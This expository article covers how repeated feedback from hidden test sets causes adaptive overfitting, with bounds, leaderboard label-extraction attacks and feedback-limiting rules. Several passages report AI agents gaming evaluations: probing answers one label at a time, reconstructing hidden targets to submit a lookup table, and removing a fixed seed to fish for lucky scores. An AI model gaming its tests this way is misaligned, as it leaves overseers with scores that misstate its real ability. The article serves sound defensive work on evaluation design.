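# Limiting feedback from a hidden test set to prevent overfitting

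## What a hidden test set is for and why repeated use wears it out

A hidden test set, which statisticians also call a holdout, is a collection of examples that the developers of a machine learning model never see and that someone else uses only to score what they build. A model can fit its training data so closely that it has in effect memorised the answers, so a high score on that data is poor evidence of how it will do on new cases. The hidden examples stand in for those new cases. The practice is about as old as the field. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be its first use to Woody Bledsoe, who had handwritten characters from 50 people around 1960. He used the characters from 40 of them to fit a recogniser and those from the other 10 to test it.

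Several organisations now run hidden tests for outside developers. NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme in summer 2026. According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), NIST keeps the datasets hidden, runs the models developers submit, and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. Google DeepMind (2026) has described a set-up with cryptographic checks in which an outside evaluator never sees Gemini's weights and Google never sees the evaluator's prompts.

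These arrangements stop developers from reading the test items but don't limit what they can learn from the scores. A score depends on the particular prompts in the test, so a developer who gets a score back, changes the model and submits again has learned a little about those prompts.

### A safety test with 5,000 prompts

In a hidden safety test, for example, an operator keeps 5,000 prompts secret. A submitter sends in a model, and the operator runs it on every prompt and marks each response as safe or unsafe. The score is the share of responses marked safe. Each submission is a query, and whatever the operator sends back is the reply. The submitter then works on the model and may submit another version.

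The submitter could be a company's safety team or an AI agent working alone. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied such agents, built on Anthropic's Claude. At each step the agent edits a training script, trains a model, sends it for scoring and uses the reply to decide what to try next. The scoring set held 5,000 examples in three of their eight tasks, so that size is realistic.

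Every model in this test has two scores. The measured score is the share of the 5,000 prompts that it handles safely. The true score is the share it would handle safely across the whole population of prompts from which the operator drew the 5,000. In symbols, let $x_i(f)$ be 1 if model $f$ handles prompt $i$ safely and 0 if it does not. With $n$ prompts,

$$\hat{s}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(f), \qquad s(f) = \mathbb{E}[x(f)],$$

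where $\hat{s}$ is the measured score, $s$ is the true score, and the expectation runs over a fresh prompt from the population. The operator can only observe $\hat{s}$. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model wants $s$.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation statistics, makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It calls performance on the questions in the set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy." The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the effect of which questions happened to be in the benchmark. NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

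The calculations below assume that the prompts are independent draws from a single population. If a supplier wrote a hundred near-copies of one prompt, they would carry little more information than a single prompt, and the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. The prompts may also come from the wrong population. Hardt and Recht describe a dataset of handwritten digits in which census employees wrote the training part and high school students wrote the test part. Scores on one part were a poor guide to scores on the other until the makers of the MNIST benchmark reshuffled the data. MLCommons avoids this mismatch by splitting a single pool of prompts into the practice test and the hidden test, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Even a perfect draw supports conclusions only about the population it came from, and NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns users not to expect similar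 results on new data and tasks.

### One model, scored once

Suppose a team submits one finished model and never submits another. The team knew nothing about the prompts, so the model would have been the same whichever 5,000 the operator drew. Scoring it is like drawing 5,000 balls from an urn in which an unknown but fixed fraction are white. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give this independence between model and test set as the reason the measured score is a valid estimate.

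How good an estimate? Wassily Hoeffding proved the standard answer in 1963. When we average $n$ independent quantities, each confined to a fixed range, the bound on the chance of missing the expected value by more than some margin shrinks exponentially, both in $n$ and in the square of the margin. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums. Here each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and dividing the sum by $n$ turns it into

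$$\Pr\big(|\hat{s}(f) - s(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To get an error margin, the operator picks an acceptable risk of being wrong, $\delta$, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 40$ is about 3.69. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0192, or about 1.9 percentage points. If the model handles 93% of the prompts safely, the operator can report with 95% confidence that its true score lies between 91.1% and 94.9%.

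The formula does not depend on the size of the population or on anything about the model. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts would give a margin of about 1.2 points. The bound is wider than necessary for models that score near 0% or 100%, because averages there fluctuate less than averages near 50%. Bertran and colleagues use a tighter version for classification tasks that cuts the margin by up to about half.

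### Many models, all fixed in advance

Now suppose the team submits 100 models, all trained before the first score comes back. A margin that fails at most 5% of the time for one model isn't guaranteed to hold for all 100 at once, because the risks can add up. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates this problem with an XKCD cartoon in which enough colours of jelly bean are tested for a link with acne that one eventually passes the usual 5% threshold for significance.

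The repair is simple. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With $k$ models, the chance that any measured score misses its true score by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and the margin that covers all of them at once is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

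The number of models sits inside a logarithm, which sits inside a square root. For the 5,000-prompt test at 95% confidence the margin hardly moves:

| Models fixed in advance | Error margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 |

The union bound does not require the models' scores to be independent, so it applies even though every model faces the same prompts. Picking the best of 100 models by measured score favours the lucky ones, but the margin of 2.9 points holds for all 100 simultaneously, including the one picked. If nothing else were involved, a hidden test set would practically never wear out.

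### Where the argument fails

Some draws of 5,000 prompts are unlucky for a given model, meaning that they happen to suit it unusually well or unusually badly. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these draws have a combined probability of at most 5%, but each model has its own unlucky draws. A team that chooses its model before seeing any scores can't tailor the choice to the operator's draw. Once it has seen a score, it knows something about that draw and can use this to choose a model that scores better on it than on most others.

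Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, put the point in one line of notation. If $R_t$ is the reply to submission $f_t$, then an adaptive submitter chooses

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, R_1, \ldots, f_{t-1}, R_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever procedure the submitter follows. The reply $R_1$ depends on the test prompts, $f_2$ depends on $R_1$, and so $f_2$ depends on the test prompts too. We can no longer treat the 5,000 outcomes $x_i(f_2)$ as independent draws whose average should settle near $s(f_2)$, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them. Nor does the union bound over the $k$ submissions rescue the situation. That list did not exist before the test began, and a valid bound has to cover every model that the submitter would have sent after some other sequence of replies. (Counting those possible sequences is how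 the theory recovers a margin.)

A small calculation shows how quickly repeated use can inflate a test score. A team starts from a weak model with a true score of 50% and has 40 tweaks to try. Each tweak reverses the model's behaviour on a different kind of prompt. In the full population of prompts, each kind makes up 2%, and the model handles exactly half of each kind safely, so every tweak breaks as much as it fixes and no combination of tweaks changes the true score. On the 5,000-prompt test, each kind accounts for about 100 prompts, and chance alone typically makes a tweak gain or lose about 10. The team submits the original model, then each tweak by itself, and finally a model containing every tweak that raised the measured score. About half the tweaks are included, with an average gain of 8 prompts each, so the final model gains about 160 prompts, or 3.2 percentage points, even though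 it is no safer than the original.

If all 42 models had been fixed in advance, the union bound would have given a margin of 2.7 points. The team did fix 41 of them in advance and needed the replies only for the last one. Keeping the changes that help is ordinary engineering rather than cheating, and Dwork and colleagues list tuning a model's settings, selecting input features and deciding when to stop training among the everyday ways people reuse a holdout adaptively. The result is adaptive overfitting, in which the measured score exceeds the true score because the replies led the submitter to choices that fit quirks of the test items.

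In the worst case, the gap between test score and true performance grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For $k$ submissions to a test set of $n$ items, Hardt and Recht give an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ if the submissions are adaptive, compared with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ if they are fixed in advance. Once $k$ reaches $n$, the adaptive bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful.

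Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth began the systematic study of the problem, under the name adaptive data analysis, with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). Statisticians already had techniques for special cases, mostly those with a single round of adaptive choice. Dwork and her colleagues asked what an operator can guarantee when the analyst may use the replies in any way.

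They also explained why the standard remedy, using fresh data for every new question, is rarely practical. An operator who expects 50 submissions and wants separate prompts for each must either find 250,000 prompts or split the existing 5,000 into batches of 100. A batch of 100 has a margin of 13.6 points, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly safe model from a poor one.

Worst cases are not typical, and early evidence from competitions is mixed on how much overfitting reuse causes. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, scores entries on one part of the test data during a contest and on an untouched part when it ends. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused part. Blum and Hardt analysed the submission files from one Kaggle competition and found little overfitting. Bertran and colleagues cite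 later studies in which improvements on heavily reused benchmarks mostly carried over to fresh test items. An operator cannot tell real progress from 160 lucky prompts by looking at the measured scores alone.

### What the operator can control

An operator who cannot supply fresh prompts can still limit what each submitter learns from the old ones, and has three choices to make.

The operator of a hidden test set can limit feedback by making each reply less detailed or by giving fewer replies. A full score on 5,000 prompts can take 5,001 different values, while a pass-or-fail reply has two. AILuminate's public results use five grades, from Poor to Excellent, which MLCommons bases on the percentage of responses that violate its standard. To limit the number of replies, the operator can set a maximum number of queries before the test begins. Kaggle has relied mainly on restricting how often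 teams may resubmit and, to some extent, on restricting the numerical precision of the scores. Blum and Hardt regarded both restrictions as "poorly understood heuristics" because nobody had worked out how much accuracy they provided.

Finally, the operator can choose which submissions get an informative reply. Blum and Hardt proposed repeating the old best score unless a new model beats it by a clear margin. Bertran and colleagues went further in one experiment and told their agents only "improved" or "not improved" after each attempt.

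These choices trade off against one another. Ten full scores may reveal more or less than a hundred pass-or-fail replies, and an operator cannot tell which without measuring both in the same unit.

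## How much an unrestricted score gives away

To show how badly full scores can mislead, Blum and Hardt described a submitter who does no work on the task at all. Their test has $n$ items, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the operator answers every submission with the share of labels it got right. The submitter follows a short recipe:

1. Answer all $n$ items by coin flip, and repeat this to make $k$ different submissions.
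2. Send them in and note the scores.
3. Keep the submissions that scored one half or better and throw away the rest.
4. Make a final submission by majority vote, giving each item the answer that most of the kept submissions gave it.

The final submission beats chance on the hidden test set but not on other data. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) gets more information from the same scores by reversing every answer in any submission that scored below one half. A set of guesses that was 49% right becomes 51% right, so every submission contributes to the vote.

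### The arithmetic of the majority vote

We can work out the expected result for Zheng's version. A coin-flip submission gets about half the labels right, give or take a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$ labels. For 5,000 items that is about 35 labels. A normally distributed quantity lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, then, a typical submission has about 28 more right answers than the 2,500 expected from chance. On any one item it is right with probability

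$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which comes to 50.6% for 5,000 items.

An edge that small is useless in one submission, but it adds up in a vote. Among $k$ submissions, the number with the right answer to a given item averages $k/2 + 0.4k/\sqrt{n}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The majority is right whenever this number exceeds $k/2$. Dividing the edge by the standard deviation gives $0.8\sqrt{k/n}$, and so the final submission has an expected measured score of

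$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{s}] \approx \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

On a 5,000-item test, the measured score is about 53% after 50 queries, 60% after 500 and 79% after 5,000. The true score stays at 50% because coin flips carry no information about items outside the test. The error after 5,000 queries is therefore 29 points. If the same number of submissions were fixed in advance, the margin of error would be 3.5 points.

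When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the gain is close to $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$. Hardt and Recht give the same square-root growth for the worst case, so a submitter can reach worst-case growth with a few lines of code. Blum and Hardt prove a result of the same order that holds with probability 2/3.

They also simulated the attack with 12,000 labels. They computed the public score on 4,000 of them, rounded it to 0.00001 as Kaggle did, and averaged five repetitions. The public score became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Their method discards about half the submissions, so $k$ in the formula becomes $k/2$. With that change, the formula gives a public score of 61% after 1,000 submissions. Zheng attacked a simulated leaderboard of 1,000 items, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, where the formula gives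 79%.

Fine rounding does not prevent the attack. Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 5,000 items that is 1.4 percentage points, so the attack still works when scores are rounded to the nearest whole point. Kaggle's five decimals are precise enough for the attack on any test set of up to ten billion items.

Keeping the items secret does not stop the attack either. Competitors in a Kaggle contest can see the test items but not the labels, while the operator of the 5,000-prompt test shows submitters neither. Suppose some of those prompts call for a refusal and others for help. The submitter can build a model that turns the text of each prompt into a scrambled number, then refuses if the number is odd and helps if it is even. Each new scrambling rule acts as a new set of coin flips, and the final model takes a majority vote among the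 rules.

### One label at a time

The majority vote extracts a faint hint about every item from each reply. An exact score also lets a submitter learn one label with certainty. The submitter sends in a set of answers, then resubmits it with one answer changed. On a 5,000-item test with two possible answers per item, the score rises by 0.02 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the original was right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic's AI research agents used this trick on the five test items they were least sure of.

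An exact ranking can reveal the answers even when the scores are hidden. Zheng describes a submitter with two accounts, A and B. Account A submits a random guess, and account B submits the same guess with one answer changed. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer to that item. The submitter then takes the better set of answers, changes another item and submits it from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right; otherwise it was wrong. The submitter repeats this until every answer is correct.

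A submitter who can't see the test items can't target a particular one, but can still change the model's behaviour on a narrow range of prompts and see whether the score changes, as the team with 40 tweaks was doing.

### Log-loss: many labels in one reply

When the score is accuracy, each item adds either nothing or $1/n$, so the submitter has little control over how much an item adds. Many contests instead use log-loss. The submitter states a probability for every possible class of every item, and the score is the average penalty over the items, where the penalty on an item is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to its true class. The submitter therefore controls how much each possible label would add to the score, and can choose these amounts so that every combination of labels produces a different score.

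Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes. For the first item the submitter states probabilities that would cost 2, 1 or 0.70, depending on the true class. For the second item the possible costs are 8, 4 or 0.02. The reply is the average of the two costs that apply:

| | Second item is class 1 | Second item is class 2 | Second item is class 3 |
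|---|---|---|---|
| First item is class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine values differ, so a reply of 3 means that the first item belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. An accuracy score on the same two items could take only three values.

Whitehill tried this in a live 2017 Kaggle contest to sort cervical scans into three categories. The test set had 512 images, and competitors could request the log-loss on all of them up to five times a day. In each query, Whitehill filled in the labels already known, gave carefully chosen probabilities to a few new images, and assigned one third to every class for the remaining images. Whitehill could then calculate how much the known and remaining images contributed to the loss and subtract it. A computer search found the one combination of new labels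 that matched the rest of the loss.

Most queries revealed four or six labels. Six labels with three possible values each have 729 combinations, and each combination must produce a score that remains distinct after rounding. Whitehill never found probabilities that achieved this for seven labels, which have 2,187 combinations. After 98 rounds, the submission had a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth among 848 contestants, although Whitehill had never trained a model on the scans. The limit of five queries a day only stretched the attack to about 20 days. Kaggle awarded the prizes using a larger test set, which included the 512 images as a quarter of its data, and the submission dropped to 225th on that set.

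In principle a single reply can reveal a whole test set. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, assign a different prime number $p_i$ to each item and submit $p_i/(1+p_i)$ as the probability that its label is 1. With $N$ items and a reported log-loss $L$, rearranging the definition gives

$$\prod_{i:\,\text{label}_i = 1} p_i \;=\; e^{-NL}\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1+p_i).$$

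The submitter knows everything on the right-hand side. With five items and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the product on the right is 6,912. A log-loss of 0.747 then makes the whole right-hand side 165. The only set of primes that multiplies to 165 is 3, 5 and 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are 1 and the other two are 0.

The primes and their products soon grow too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so on a standard machine one query reliably recovered at most 10 labels. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 labels of a well-known set of film reviews with 5,000 queries, five labels per query, in about 53 milliseconds of computing. They used scores at full machine precision, so a contest that rounds scores to a few decimals would reveal less per query. They also show that adding noise of a known maximum size to the scores doesn't by itself prevent full recovery, though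 the submitter may need more queries.

Some operators compute the score on a secret part of the test set. Whitehill showed in simulation that a modified attack still works if that part stays the same between queries.

### Errors reported case by case

A reply that lists the error on each case reveals the hidden answers even faster, because the submitter no longer has to work out each case's error from a total. Suppose the hidden answer to a case is a number and the operator reports the absolute error of each prediction. If the submitter predicts 10 and the error is 3, the answer is either 7 or 13, and the submitter can find out which with a second prediction. When the reported error for a case is an average over many hidden numbers, each reply gives the submitter another equation, and recovering the numbers takes roughly as many replies as there are numbers.

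*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, introduces a set of 134 tasks on which AI agents work for at least 12 hours each. While the benchmark was being built, one agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder. It treated the absolute error on each case as an equation and reconstructed the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a lookup table, which scored 1.000. The best submission the researchers observed that used an actual physics model scored 0.165.

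The benchmark already kept the hidden answers in a separate container that the agent could not open, but the agent got the answers from the replies. In response to this and other exploits, the *EdgeBench* team revised or dropped the affected tasks, cut back or aggregated feedback that could reveal hidden targets, and enforced submission limits and waiting times between submissions. Aggregation removes most of the leak, because a task with 100 cases then yields one equation per reply instead of 100. The team does not report how much information the revised replies still carry, and says that these controls do not rule out every adaptive attack.

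### Drift without any attempt to extract answers

Developers can inflate the measured score without trying to recover the answer key. Most just try changes and keep whatever scores best. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a model to a 5,000-item test, and every version has a true score of 80%. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.57 points. If the scores are independent, the highest will be on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 81.4%. In practice, versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so their scores differ less and the gain is smaller. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the expected gain falls by half, to 0.7 points.

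The expected measured scores below are for a submitter who starts with coin-flip guesses on a test of 5,000 two-answer items. The true score is 50% in every case.

| Queries | Best single guess | One label at a time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 53% |
| 500 | 52.1% | 55% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 52.6% | 100% | 79% |

Picking the best guess soon brings little further gain because it ignores the information in every score but the highest, whereas the majority vote uses all the scores. Up to about 1,900 queries, the majority vote also beats learning the labels one by one, because weak evidence about 5,000 items raises the score more than certainty about a few hundred. Ordinary development falls between the first column and the last. A team that keeps every change that raised the score, and builds the next version on it, combines scores much as the majority vote does.

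Selection does more damage when the scores are noisy or the test is tiny. In an *EdgeBench* task based on the computer game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results improved its odds of one lucky evaluation. The best of its 311 submissions scored 1,501, while the average was 484. In a task to teach a simulated robot to walk, the operator initially scored every submission on the same single episode. One agent reached 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The team now scores such tasks on several hidden seeds.

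How often agents turn to extraction probably depends on how much time they have and how many replies they get. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution whenever they asked. They flagged 4.4% of 4,800 runs as likely hill-climbing on the tool, with as many as 111 calls in a run. One task had 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, and an agent with enough calls could have found every answer by trial and error. The tool raised average accuracy on that task from 71% to 73% for one model and from 68% to 72% for the other, so most agents cannot have done this. But those runs lasted at most 20 minutes, whereas the agent that reconstructed the fluid-flow targets had hours.

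In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found that ordinary drift toward overfitting is often small among human competitors. An operator may be able to spot crude extraction in the submission log, for instance from a long run of entries that each differ in one answer, but drift leaves no such trace.

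## Counting bits and turning them into an error margin

Before the test starts, an operator can work out how much drift is possible by counting the different sequences of replies the submitter could receive. Dwork and colleagues proved that this count and the size of the test set give an error margin that holds however the submitter uses the replies.

### The tree of possible submissions

Suppose the operator of the 5,000-prompt safety test answers each submission only with "pass" or "fail", and the submitter writes down a complete plan before the test begins. The plan names a first model, then one model to send next if the first passes and another if it fails. By the third submission there are four possible histories of replies, so the plan names four models for that submission. After $k$ replies, it names $2^k$ models for the next one.

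The plan forms a tree in which each point holds one model and each reply selects a branch. The test prompts determine which path the submitter takes, but the models in the tree would be the same whichever 5,000 prompts the operator drew. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each model the submitter could have sent, even though adaptive choice rules out applying it directly to the models the submitter actually sends.

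Real teams don't write such plans, but the argument only requires that some plan would describe the team's behaviour. The operator never needs to see it. Such a plan exists if each submission depends only on the replies and on things unrelated to the test prompts, such as random training seeds, fresh training data and ideas that came from elsewhere. Bertran and colleagues hold these unrelated influences at fixed values and prove the margin for those values. Because the guarantee holds for every value, it also holds when the values vary.

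### The theorem and its proof

Write $S$ for the hidden test set, $T(S)$ for the transcript of replies it produces, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of all transcripts that could occur. For each transcript $t$, let $B_t$ be the collection of unlucky test sets, meaning those on which the model that follows $t$ has a measured score at least $\varepsilon$ away from its true score. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then reads:

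$$\text{if } \Pr[S \in B_t] \le \beta \text{ for every fixed } t, \text{ then } \Pr[S \in B_{T(S)}] \le |\mathcal{T}| \cdot \beta.$$

In words, adaptivity multiplies the probability of a bad result by at most the number of possible transcripts.

The proof takes one line. If the test set is unlucky for the model that the submitter actually sends, it is unlucky for at least one model on the full list. By the union bound,

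$$\Pr[S \in B_{T(S)}] \le \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \Pr[S \in B_t] \le |\mathcal{T}| \cdot \beta.$$

This is the same step that covered 100 models fixed in advance, except that the list now includes every model the plan could call for, most of which nobody will ever build.

The proof holds for any definition of "unlucky", so the theorem also covers other mistakes, such as wrongly declaring one model safer than another. The proof also doesn't require the test items to be independent. The operator needs independence only when using Hoeffding's inequality to find $\beta$.

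### From bits to percentage points

A list of $2^b$ transcripts has a description length of $b$ bits, because $b$ yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any one of them. Hoeffding's inequality gives $\beta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for a single fixed model. The chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more after $b$ bits of feedback is therefore at most $2^b \cdot 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

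$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With no feedback, $b$ is zero and the formula reduces to the margin for a single model, which is 1.9 points for 5,000 prompts at 95% confidence. Fifty pass-or-fail replies add $50 \times 0.693 = 34.7$ to the numerator, and $\ln 40$ adds another 3.7. Dividing the total by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 6.2 points.

| Bits of feedback | Possible transcripts | Error margin (percentage points) |
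|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 6.2 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 8.5 |
| 500 | about $10^{150}$ | 18.7 |
| 5,000 | about $10^{1505}$ | 58.9 |

The error margin stays small even for a list of $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) models because large errors are extremely rare for any one model. A fixed model's test score differs from its true score by 6.2 points or more with probability at most $4.4 \times 10^{-17}$. Multiplying that by $2^{50}$ gives at most a 5% chance that any model on the list is off by that much.

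The 6.2-point margin applies to the 51st submission, which the submitter chooses after seeing 50 replies. To get a margin that covers all 51 submissions at once, an operator has to count every model in the tree, not only those at the ends of the branches. The tree has fewer than $2^{51}$ models, so one extra bit is enough, and the margin still rounds to 6.2 points. That is less than half the 13.6-point margin from separate batches of 100 prompts.

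When $b$ is large, the confidence term has little effect and the margin is close to $0.59\sqrt{b/n}$, so it depends almost entirely on the number of bits per test item. One bit per hundred items gives a margin of roughly 6 percentage points on a test of any size.

### Clever submitters and private searches

The formula does not depend on the submitter's skill, because the proof covers every possible plan, including the one that makes the most damaging use of the replies. In the survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith (2017) likewise defines a reply rule as accurate only if it works for every population and every analyst who sees the replies but never the data.

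The number of models the submitter tries in private does not appear in the bound either. A team might train a million models, compare them on its own practice prompts and submit one. The hidden prompts affect that choice only through earlier replies, so the private search adds no branches to the tree. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with the classical theory of overfitting, which limits the error by limiting the complexity of the functions a learner can output. Their bound makes no assumption about complexity, so a model with a trillion parameters gets the same margin as a list of keyword rules.

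A private search matters only if the hidden test set helps to pick the winner. Suppose the team sends all one million models and the operator replies with the name of the best one. The reply is one of a million possible names, which is about 20 bits. The formula then gives a margin of 4.2 points, the same as the union bound gave for a million models fixed in advance.

The number of queries matters only because it affects how many bits the replies reveal. The log-loss attacks showed that one reply with enough digits can reveal a whole test set. Smith points out that the analyst's second query can then average 100% on the dataset and close to zero in the population, so a cap of two queries doesn't protect the test set unless the number of digits in each reply is also limited.

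### Rules for counting

In 2017, Aaron Roth and Adam Smith taught PhD seminars on adaptive data analysis at Penn and Boston University. They wrote lecture notes together, which Roth announced in *Adaptive Data Analysis Class Notes* (2017). A later seminar at Ruhr University Bochum followed those notes, and its programme, CITS's *Oberseminar über Differential Privacy* (2019), lists three sessions on description length.

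The course treats the bit count as a property of the operator's reply rule, called transcript compressibility. A rule is transcript compressible to $b$ bits if each submission strategy can lead to at most $2^b$ possible transcripts. The operator can therefore calculate the margin without knowing anything about the submitters. Helm's slides for one of the Bochum sessions, *Description Length Bounds II* (2019), set out the properties that make the count easy to track.

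If one set of replies is compressible to $b_1$ bits and another to $b_2$, both together are compressible to $b_1 + b_2$. This holds even when the second set of questions depends on the first set of replies, because the number of branches at each point of the tree depends on how many replies the operator could give, not on what the submitter asked. For example, forty pass-or-fail replies followed by three reports on a five-grade scale come to $40 + 3\log_2 5$, or about 47 bits.

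Ten full scores reveal slightly more than a hundred pass-or-fail replies. A full score on 5,000 prompts can take 5,001 values, which is 12.3 bits, so ten of them come to 123 bits and a margin of 9.4 points. A hundred pass-or-fail replies come to 100 bits and a margin of 8.5 points.

Processing the replies further does not widen the margin, because whatever the submitter computes from them adds no new transcripts. The operator could also expand each "fail" into a ten-page letter without widening the margin, as long as nothing in the letter depends on the test items beyond the word "fail". A letter from a reviewer who has read the failed responses can reveal more. A 100-word note written with a vocabulary of 1,000 words could take $1{,}000^{100}$ values, or almost 1,000 bits, and the margin after one such note is 26 points. Most of those word sequences are nonsense, so the true figure is lower,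 but the operator has no easy way to prove how much lower.

Rare events are cheap to encode. Suppose the operator answers "below the threshold" to every submission until one exceeds it, and then stops the test. With $k$ submissions there are only $k + 1$ possible transcripts, since the first success can come at any of $k$ places or not at all. Helm gives the cost as $\log(k+1)$ bits. For 1,000 submissions that is 10 bits instead of 1,000, and the margin is 3.3 points instead of 26.4. The saving comes from the stopping rule. If the operator would have carried on after a success, the submitter faces up to $2^{1000}$ transcripts, even if every reply turns out to be "below". (Rules that tolerate a few successes before stopping keep much of the saving.)

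### How much slack the bound leaves

The majority-vote demonstration shows that a bound covering every possible submitter isn't far too pessimistic, at least for hostile submitters. The attack needs only one bit from each score, indicating whether the submission did better or worse than one half, so an operator who gave only pass-or-fail replies with a pass mark of 50% would still be fully exposed to it.

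After $k$ replies, the attack inflates the measured score by about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$, a little over half the formula's margin of about $0.59\sqrt{k/n}$. With 500 replies on a 5,000-item test, the attack adds 10 points, and the margin is 18.7. Any formula that uses only the number of bits and the number of items has to cover this attack, so its margin can't be much less than half the present one.

A reply that names the best of many candidates comes closer still to the limit. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who reports the largest of $m$ independent, normally distributed estimates. The choice carries $\log m$ of information, and as $m$ grows, the average inflation approaches the limit set by that information. For a million coin-flip submissions to a 5,000-item test, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by about 3.4 percentage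 points on average. Naming one of a million submissions takes about 20 bits, for which the limit is 3.7 points.

Ordinary developers probably fall well below these figures, because they don't design submissions to extract as much as possible from each reply, and they could have predicted many of the replies they get. Counting transcripts doesn't account for this, because it counts an expected reply the same as a surprising one.

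### Max-information

Dwork and colleagues introduced a measure that does depend on how surprising each reply is. A reply changes what an observer should believe about the test set, making some draws of the 5,000 prompts more probable and others less. The max-information between the test set $S$ and the transcript $T$ is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\Pr[S = s \mid T = t] \le 2^k \cdot \Pr[S = s]$$

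holds for every test set $s$ and every transcript $t$. In other words, no transcript makes any particular test set more than $2^k$ times as probable as it was before.

Suppose a model would fail on 1 in 100 draws of the prompts. A "fail" rules out 99% of the draws and makes each remaining draw 100 times as probable, so the max-information of this one reply is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. A "pass" gives the submitter almost no information. The description length is only one bit, which is consistent with the 6.6 bits once each reply is weighted by its probability. The factor is 100 with probability 0.01 and $1/0.99$ with probability 0.99, so its average is exactly 2, which corresponds to one bit.

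Because rare replies can push the maximum so high, Dwork and colleagues mostly work with an approximate version that sets aside outcomes with a small total probability $\beta$. If the approximate max-information is $k$, then for any bad event

$$\Pr[\text{bad event}] \le 2^k \cdot \Pr[\text{bad event if } S \text{ and } T \text{ were independent}] + \beta.$$

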